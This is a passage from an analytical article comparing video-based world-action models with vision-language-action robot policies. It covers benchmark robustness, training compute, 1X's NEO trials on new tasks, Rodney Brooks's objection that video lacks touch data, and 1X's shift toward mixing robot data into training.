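LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 13.7 points on the original two-armed tasks and by 15.6 points on the changed ones, so most of its lead existed before the changes. On LIBERO-Plus, Cosmos Policy was slightly ahead of π0.5 on the original tasks but 3.5 points behind on the changed ones. The overall scores therefore don't show that video models are generally more robust. LingBot-VA did hold up far better under new lighting and among extra objects, but moving the camera cut its success to less than a third of the original rate.

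The best evidence for video-based policies here is that Cosmos Policy needed little robot data. It started from a video model and trained directly on demonstrations of the benchmark tasks, while π0.5 had first trained on many kinds of robot and web data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that VLAs can match the robustness of WAMs but typically need more varied training data. LingBot-VA is a weaker example because it trained on 16,000 hours of robot data.

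The models faced the same disturbances but were trained by different groups. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves, whereas LingBot-VA's developers prepared LingBot-VA. Software can also affect scores as much as the choice of model. The older VLA π0 has a published score of 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus, but Zhang and colleagues got 69.4% when they reran it, a difference as large as LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5.

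All of these tests took place in simulation, and none of the seven changes required a new movement. They measured, for example, whether a robot could still pick up a bowl under different lighting, while 1X claims that NEO can iron without having practiced. DreamZero's own trials are closer to testing that claim because they included new tasks, on which DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as VLAs.

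### Changing the starting model

Two October papers compare design choices more carefully. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, point out that a typical VLA and a typical WAM differ in three ways: the pretrained model they start from, whether they learn to predict the future, and whether they generate that future while the robot works. The researchers designed a recipe that works with different starting models. During training, a side branch of the network uses the current image to predict how a second, frozen network will encode a later one. The training program then minimizes

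total error = error in the commands + *λ* × error in the predicted encoding

where *λ* sets how much the prediction counts. The researchers remove the side branch after training, so the robot never generates a picture. They tested the policies on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks.

| Starting model | Trained on commands only | With prediction of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model (Qwen3.5) | 77.0% | 81.1% |
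| Image generator (Ovis-U1) | 61.4% | 80.0% |
| Video generator (Wan 2.2) | 45.6% | 64.5% |

Learning to predict the future helped all three models, but the video generator came last, the opposite of what one would expect from 1X's argument. Its policy did especially badly when the camera moved, succeeding 25% of the time against 81% for the vision-language model, but it followed reworded instructions better, with 93% against 72%.

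The table doesn't settle the argument, because the models also differ in size and in how they connect to the action network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The connection seems to matter a great deal. *Faster-WAM* (2026), which puts more of the system's capacity into the video model, reports 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus from the same version of Wan, 26.8 points more than Fast-WAM. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, about two points above π0.5, although changes of viewpoint remained a weakness. Scores vary so widely among WAMs that one low score is weak evidence against video pretraining. Yu and colleagues' policies also never generate video, and the *iWAM* results suggest that generation helps most in unfamiliar situations.

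*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) reports that adding any of four kinds of future prediction to a VLA improved on a version that learned only actions. The gains were larger on longer tasks. This suggests that a VLA can get some of the benefit of a world model without starting from a video generator.

*Flex-π* (2026) makes a stronger argument for video. It describes a WAM that succeeded in 94.6% of attempts on RoboTwin. The best VLA in the comparison reached 93.9%, but only after pretraining on about 38,100 hours of data, 76 times as much as Flex-π's roughly 500 hours. Without that pretraining, the VLA scored 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, about ten points below Flex-π. If this holds on real robots, it supports 1X's claim that video can replace a lot of teleoperation, which is the part of its argument that matters most to the company.

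Simulated scores are a poor guide to performance on real robots, however. X-VLA, another VLA, scores higher than π0.5 on the original LIBERO tasks, with 98.1% against 96.9%. On the real robots of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with standardized hardware, π0.5 succeeded in 17% of attempts and X-VLA in 2%, according to *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026). The RoboDojo tasks are different and harder, but X-VLA's lead in simulation didn't carry over to them. *OpenWAM* (2026) describes an evaluation of a WAM on all 18 of RoboDojo's real-robot tasks under the official protocol, so the benchmark now covers both families. Comparing two finished systems on it still can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of their other differences.

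### The cost of learning from video

Video is cheap to collect but expensive to train on. NVIDIA's guide compares training costs with a common rule of thumb:

*C* ≈ 6*NT*

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters being trained, and *T* is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text, images or video. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

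The guide applies this to a DreamZero-style system, including the training of its video model, and to VLA Foundry, a small VLA whose developers trained every stage from scratch.

| Stage | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video model, general training | 14 billion | 500 billion | 42 × 10²¹ |
| Video model, robot training | 14 billion | 107 billion | 9 × 10²¹ |
| VLA, language | 1.2 billion | 800 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
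| VLA, images and text | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 0.4 × 10²¹ |
| VLA, robot training | 1.7 billion | 56 billion | 0.6 × 10²¹ |

Training the video system takes about 51 × 10²¹ operations, 7.4 times the VLA's 6.9 × 10²¹. The video system trains on fewer tokens, so the whole gap comes from its larger size. With 1.7 billion parameters and the same tokens, it would need only about 6 × 10²¹ operations. But a video model that small might not work well enough, since the 5-billion-parameter version of DreamZero did much worse than the full one.

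A lab that downloads a pretrained model only has to do the robot training. For that stage, DreamZero used about 16 times as much compute as VLA Foundry, partly because a DreamZero training example contains around 8,400 tokens and a VLA Foundry example about 550. Some VLAs need far more compute than VLA Foundry, though. MolmoAct2's robot training took the equivalent of 9.8 × 10²¹ operations, slightly more than DreamZero's. 1X also started from a finished video model in January, but its new lab would have to do the general training itself.

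These are rough lower limits. Wan's developers haven't published its token count, so the guide uses the 500 billion figure from another video model, Summer-22B. The estimate leaves out data preparation, communication between chips, the networks that compress the video, and some of the computation that relates tokens to one another. It also covers only computing, while a full comparison would include teleoperators' wages, where a video-based system is supposed to save money.

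### What VLAs still do better

VLAs are usually faster. When Zhang and colleagues ran the policies on the same hardware, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to produce 50 commands. Cosmos Policy took 390 milliseconds to produce 16, and LingBot-VA took 480 milliseconds to produce 32 with the settings meant for real robots. LingBot-VA beat π0.5 in the RoboTwin tests, but it ran with many more cleanup steps there and took 5.2 seconds, 83 times as long as π0.5. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their tests, partly because it needs more than 15 minutes to warm up.

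WAMs that skip video generation have nearly closed this gap. *ResWAM* (2026) reports 92 milliseconds per prediction and less computation than π0.5. 1X's January design can't skip video generation because it needs the finished clip.

VLAs have also improved through better training. π0 and π0-FAST start from the same model and finish training on the same DROID data, but they learn movements differently. π0 learns continuous movements by flow matching, which can damage what the model learned from text and images. π0-FAST turns movements into short strings of symbols, which the model predicts one at a time, as it does with words. Its RoboArena rating is 117 points higher than π0's, almost as large a difference as DreamZero's lead over π0.5. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that a strong vision-language model with a simple training recipe is fairly robust on LIBERO-Plus. Some VLAs now also use techniques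 from world models, such as the generated goal images in π0.7.

Video may have the advantage in the longer run if better video generators keep producing better robot policies, as Ye and colleagues found with DreamZero. A company that builds on video could then benefit more from other companies' progress than one that builds on VLAs. VLM4VLA, a study cited in NVIDIA's guide, found that starting a VLA from a vision-language model helped, but that the model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well the robot performed.

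Moritz Reuss, who wrote the guide, expects WAMs to become the second major approach alongside VLAs, and thinks the eventual winner will probably be a hybrid. He gives three reasons for video pretraining, all of which he presents as hypotheses. Captioned video may teach a model how words relate to physical change, a robot may be able to choose its actions more easily once it has predicted the result, and a large body of video may keep a policy from learning the quirks of a small robot dataset.

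The October experiments mostly support the idea that predicting the result helps a robot act, since doing so improved vision-language models as well as generators. 1X's argument depends more on what models learn from captioned video about words and physical change, which remains largely untested. A direct test would give a video model and a vision-language model of the same size the same robot data and action network, then try both on a real robot with tasks that neither was trained on.

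## What the 1X results show about learning from internet video

In its press release of January 12, 2026, 1X said the new model let NEO "turn any request into an AI capability on demand". The next day, TechCrunch called this claim lofty and not entirely accurate. A 1X spokesperson told the site that the robots don't immediately do a new task from video and a prompt.

That seems to contradict the technical post, in which 1X describes NEO acting on a new request within seconds, without extra training.

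The two accounts fit together if the spokesperson was talking about learning. A person can watch a video of someone folding a napkin and then fold one. NEO's January system can't use a video this way, because it takes only text and a starting image, and its ability to fold comes entirely from earlier training. NEO can attempt a new task right away, but it could learn from new footage of a customer's kitchen only after 1X had trained the model on it. eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* (2026) blurs this difference by reporting that NEO learns from internet video "much like humans do".

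The spokesperson may also have meant the robots 1X sells, since the post describes a research system that needed several GPUs. But if the spokesperson meant that NEO never tries an unfamiliar task without more training, that is incorrect, because NEO did so in the company's own trials.

As a claim about ability, "any prompt" is wrong by 1X's own figures. NEO failed all 30 attempts at pouring cereal and all 30 at drawing a smiley face, so TechCrunch's description was fair. The claim is hard to disprove if it means only that a prompt will produce some movement, because almost any request will produce some video, and almost any video will produce some movement.

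Most published reactions came from journalists and people connected with 1X, not from independent robotics researchers. The trade site Humanoid Guide said the system could be an important step if it "holds up outside curated demos". No outside group appears to have published a test of that.

### New objects, rooms, movements and kinds of contact

1X's claims about new tasks cover at least four abilities, and a robot can have one without having the others. For example, a robot that can pick up an unfamiliar mug in an unfamiliar kitchen may still be unable to whisk an egg. The evidence for some of these abilities is much better than for others.

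The best evidence about new objects comes from the annotators' ratings of videos set in invented scenes, not from the robot. 1X also shows clips of the real NEO grasping unfamiliar objects but gives no success rate for them. The measured trials did include new objects, such as an iron, but NEO also had to make a new movement with them, so either the object or the movement could have caused a failure. A better test would have NEO pick up 30 different objects once each, because 30 attempts with one object show how reliably NEO handles that object but very little about how it would handle others.

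The evidence is weakest for new settings, although 1X mentions "environments it has never encountered before" in the press release. The invented scenes changed both the room and the object, so it is unclear which change made the task harder. When 1X compared three versions, it kept each task in a single setting. A simple test would have been to repeat one task with the same bag of chips in ten different kitchens.

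1X's strongest results are on new movements. NEO succeeded at least some of the time at ironing, scrubbing and three other tasks, although the NEO data used to train the video model was nearly all picking and placing. The success rates are uncertain, but the new movements must have come from somewhere other than that data.

Skills that depend on contact are harder because the robot has to control how hard it presses or how fast something flows, as well as where its hand goes. NEO scored zero at drawing and pouring. Of the tasks it could do, it did worst at scrubbing. Ironing might be evidence that NEO can handle contact, but only if the iron had to flatten the cloth, which 1X doesn't specify.

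The two zeros may have occurred because the generated video showed the cereal box tipping in the wrong place, or because the inverse dynamics model (IDM) inferred the wrong commands from a correct video. Pouring may also have required NEO to react as the cereal came out. To test whether the video was at fault, 1X could have an operator pour the cereal by remote control while NEO's camera records it, then have NEO try again with commands the IDM infers from that recording. If NEO then poured successfully, the generated videos were probably the problem.

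### Plausible videos that a robot can't follow

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in simulation in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*. They trained an IDM on 9,637 hours of robot data and then, without training it further, gave it videos of tasks it had never seen. Some were recordings of successful attempts. Others were generated by Wan 2.2 and Cosmos, which they had fine-tuned on other tasks from the same benchmarks. The table shows how often the simulated robot succeeded.

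| What the robot followed | LIBERO | RoboTwin, easy | RoboTwin, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded commands, without the IDM | 72.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Recorded video | 57.0% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| Video from Wan 2.2 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Video from Cosmos | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Wan 2.2 with action-based training | 47.0% | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| Cosmos with action-based training | 51.7% | 57.7% | 36.4% |

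The IDM handled recordings of unfamiliar tasks fairly well, but the robot almost never succeeded with generated video. Zhao, Ye and colleagues found that the video models used much of their capacity for the background. The generated videos showed the gripper as flat, with fingers in impossible positions, or included things that weren't in the scene.

Allowing 50 tries per attempt raised Cosmos's success on LIBERO to only 5.9%. If each try had an independent 0.4% chance of success, the figure would be about 18% (1 − 0.996⁵⁰). The videos generated for a given task therefore seem to share faults, which may also be why choosing among eight videos helped NEO so little with the tissue box.

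The researchers' remedy was to correct the video models for errors that change the robot's actions. In simplified form, training minimizes

total error = usual video error + |*a*(generated) − *a*(recorded)|² + |*a*(generated) − *a*(true)|²

Here *a*(generated) is the action the IDM infers from a generated frame, *a*(recorded) is the one it infers from the real frame, and *a*(true) is the action the robot actually took. A badly drawn wall adds almost nothing to the last two terms because it barely changes the inferred action, but a misplaced finger adds a lot. 1X already uses its IDM to choose among finished checkpoints, and this method uses the same kind of signal while the video model is still being trained.

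The gain is striking because the extra training included no examples of the test tasks. Apparently, Wan and Cosmos could roughly predict what should happen in those tasks but couldn't show the gripper accurately enough for a robot to copy.

This partly supports Eric Jang, who joined 1X in 2022 and left soon after the technical post. Jang isn't a neutral observer, since he helped 1X commit to video models. He calls them "magical objects", meaning that they generalize far better than one would expect, and thinks they learn something close to what a robot needs. But according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the leading video generators have a poor understanding of physics, which is no better in the ones whose videos look more realistic. Both views can be right, because a model can correctly predict that the bowl goes on the plate but not where the fingers have to be when they close.

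However, the remedy depended on a lot of robot data. When Zhao, Ye and colleagues used their IDM to help train LingBot-VA, the method beat ordinary training only once the IDM had been trained on somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of recordings. IDMs trained from scratch without this large collection made LingBot-VA worse on LIBERO-Plus. 1X trained its IDM on only 400 hours, but it has to work for only one kind of robot, so it may need much less data.

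It is also unclear why NEO managed several new tasks when Wan and Cosmos failed almost completely in simulation. It may have helped that NEO's hands look more like those in web video and that 1X chose its model partly by the accuracy of the inferred actions. The company may also have counted success more generously than a simulator does.

### Where the ironing came from

NEO could have learned to iron from web video, the 900 hours of egocentric video, or the robot's own recordings. The vision-language model that wrote the longer captions may also have contributed by naming movements that the original captions left out.

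1X's comparison of three versions of its model separates the effects of the egocentric video and the longer captions. The second version differed from the complete model only in lacking the 900 hours of egocentric video. Both had the same captions, original generator and 70 hours of NEO data, so any consistent difference between them should come from the egocentric video. The third version also lacked that video and differed from the second only in its captions. All three versions had the web video and the NEO data, so the trials can't measure what either one added.

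The 1X results contain some indirect evidence about web video. 1X says that only the complete model ever succeeded at scrubbing a dish, and it doesn't say this about any other task. That suggests at least one version without egocentric video could do some of the other new tasks, perhaps including ironing. If so, NEO didn't need the 900 hours of egocentric video for those movements, and 1X says its robot data had no examples of them, so web video is the most likely source. This reasoning depends on 1X's description of data that outsiders can't inspect, but it is the best published evidence that internet video taught NEO something useful. Scrubbing seems to have needed the egocentric video as well.

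The model learned what NEO looks like from the 70 hours of NEO data. To find out whether it also learned useful skills from them, 1X could replace the pick-and-place recordings with 70 hours of NEO moving its arms at random, then retrain the model. If the retrained model could still push an iron but no longer pick one up, the original model probably learned the grasp from the NEO recordings and the ironing movement from human video.

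1X could learn more by removing only the ironing clips than by leaving out web video altogether. Without web video, the generator would have only 970 hours of training data and would probably produce poor videos of everything, so its failure at ironing wouldn't show much about ironing. 1X could first delete the ironing clips from the 900 hours of egocentric video and repeat the last two stages of training, which would take far less compute than training a new generator. If NEO ironed just as well, the egocentric clips of ironing weren't essential.

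1X could then remove ironing from the web video too. This would require training a generator from scratch, which the company's new lab already plans to do. Finding every clip would be difficult, since the caption of a cooking video may not mention that someone is ironing in the background. If NEO could still iron, it would have had to combine what it had learned about cloth, handles and wiping. That would be much stronger generalization than recognizing a familiar human chore and repeating it with NEO's hands.

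### What a camera doesn't record

In September 2025, four months before 1X published the system, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more basic objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch and force, which video doesn't record. He was criticizing Figure and Tesla, which had announced plans to train humanoids on video of people, but the argument applies equally to 1X. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his own company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

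One of his examples comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and then fumbling to turn it the right way. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

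Brooks also argues that neural networks learned to recognize speech and images very well after engineers put the sound and pictures into forms suited to the task, using techniques developed over decades for recording and transmitting them. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. He writes that trying to teach dexterity without one is "probably dumb". He expects it to be more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

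The woman in the match experiment did eventually light the match without fingertip touch. But she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, she could correct each mistake, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. NEO's January system had none of these advantages, since it planned from images and didn't look again while it moved.

Many chores need little touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that current robots are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimeters and says this is enough to fold towels and T-shirts. A robot can also see whether it has hold of the cloth. Most of the tasks at which NEO succeeded also tolerate small errors. A sliding door moves along its track even if the hand pushes slightly off-center, and a steamer doesn't need exact pressure. Brooks's objection fits the two tasks at which NEO failed every trial better,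 although the trials can't show that a lack of touch caused the failures.

1X largely accepts the point in *NEO's Hands* (July 2026), writing that "vision alone is insufficient for many tasks", especially with small, transparent, soft or hidden objects. The new hands have sensors in their skin and can also measure force through their joints. Their gear ratios are low, roughly 5:1 to 15:1, so a push on a finger travels back to the motor, where the robot can measure it. In many other robot hands the ratio is 100:1 or more, and friction hides most of the force.

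The listed abilities of NEO's hands include pouring tea from a kettle, which sounds like progress since the January trials. But 钟 notes that NEO didn't perform all of the demonstrated movements autonomously, so the pouring may show that its hands are good enough for the task without showing that any model has learned it. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) warns that capable hands "do not add up to capable housework" and suggests that 1X next demonstrate NEO finishing an ordinary chore alone.

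NEO's new hands address Brooks's objection about hardware much better than his objection about data. Even billions of web videos contain no record of what anyone's fingertips felt, so the model has to learn about touch from robots. 1X acknowledges this when it says that every grasp comes already labeled with force, contact and position. Brooks praises an MIT project in which a person controls a touch-sensing robot hand fixed beside their own, because it records touch together with movement. An operator using NEO's hands could collect similar data.

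Brooks also suggests that people sometimes follow a plan when they use their hands, adjusting it by touch as they go. This is closer to 1X's method, in which the generated video is the plan, but the January system did not adjust it by touch. A later system could learn the path of the iron from human video and how hard to press from NEO's own sensors.

### Practice, and a new mix of data

1X presents the January model as the beginning of robots that teach themselves. The press release was headlined "NEO's Starting to Learn On Its Own", and the technical post describes a cycle in which NEO tries tasks, its attempts are evaluated, and 1X uses the results to improve the model. 1X later quoted its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, as saying that world models would free humanoids from narrow tasks by "unlocking generalization, adaptability, and self-learning".

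The published trials don't include a completed cycle, but they show that NEO can do the first step, which is to attempt a new task and sometimes succeed. Related work suggests that the remaining steps are feasible. 1X found that its earlier simulator judged policies better as it trained on more of the robots' autonomous attempts. Even NEO's 30 failed attempts to pour cereal could help train its IDM, as failed attempts do in *EVO-WAM*, though they include no example of successful pouring.

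1X overstates its case when it writes that NEO "can only improve from here". Practice can make a policy worse if attempts are scored incorrectly. For example, if a program counts lifting the whole tissue box as pulling out a tissue, NEO will learn to lift the box.

A large fleet would make low success rates less of a problem. 1X says it can make 10,000 of the new hands this year, enough for 5,000 robots. If each robot tried a task ten times a day and succeeded 1% of the time, the fleet would succeed 500 times a day and fail 49,500 times. If the task were pouring cereal, someone would have to clean up after the failures. That favors practicing first on tasks that are easy to judge and reset, such as opening a door.

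The World Model Lab, which 1X announced in June, makes this practice part of a much broader plan to train its models on web video, first-person video of people, simulation, recordings of remotely operated robots, and NEO's own attempts. The last two can include real measurements of touch. Simulation can also supply forces, but simulated forces are only as accurate as the simulator's model of contact.

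In January, 1X said its model could handle new tasks "without pre-training on large-scale robot data". By June, it was arguing that models need to see robot data from the start of their training, and Sam Sinha, who leads the lab, said that developers had treated such data as "a second-class citizen". The two positions can be reconciled, since web video may be enough for NEO to iron a shirt some of the time but not as reliably as a product must. Still, the new plan suggests that 1X doesn't expect larger web-video models and a little fine-tuning to make NEO that reliable.

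1X also has a commercial reason to emphasize robot data, though that doesn't make the technical argument wrong. Sinha calls data the only durable "moat", meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Other companies can train on much of the same web video, or download a model already trained on it, but they don't have access to the data from thousands of NEOs.

Mixing data sources will make it harder to tell what internet video contributes. If NEO learns to pour cereal next year, the skill might come from cooking videos, simulation, demonstrations by a human operator, or a few thousand of its own failed attempts. To find out, 1X would have to train versions of the model that each leave out one source, which would be very expensive at full size. Runway compared web and robot video using small models, and 1X could do the same before committing to a large one.
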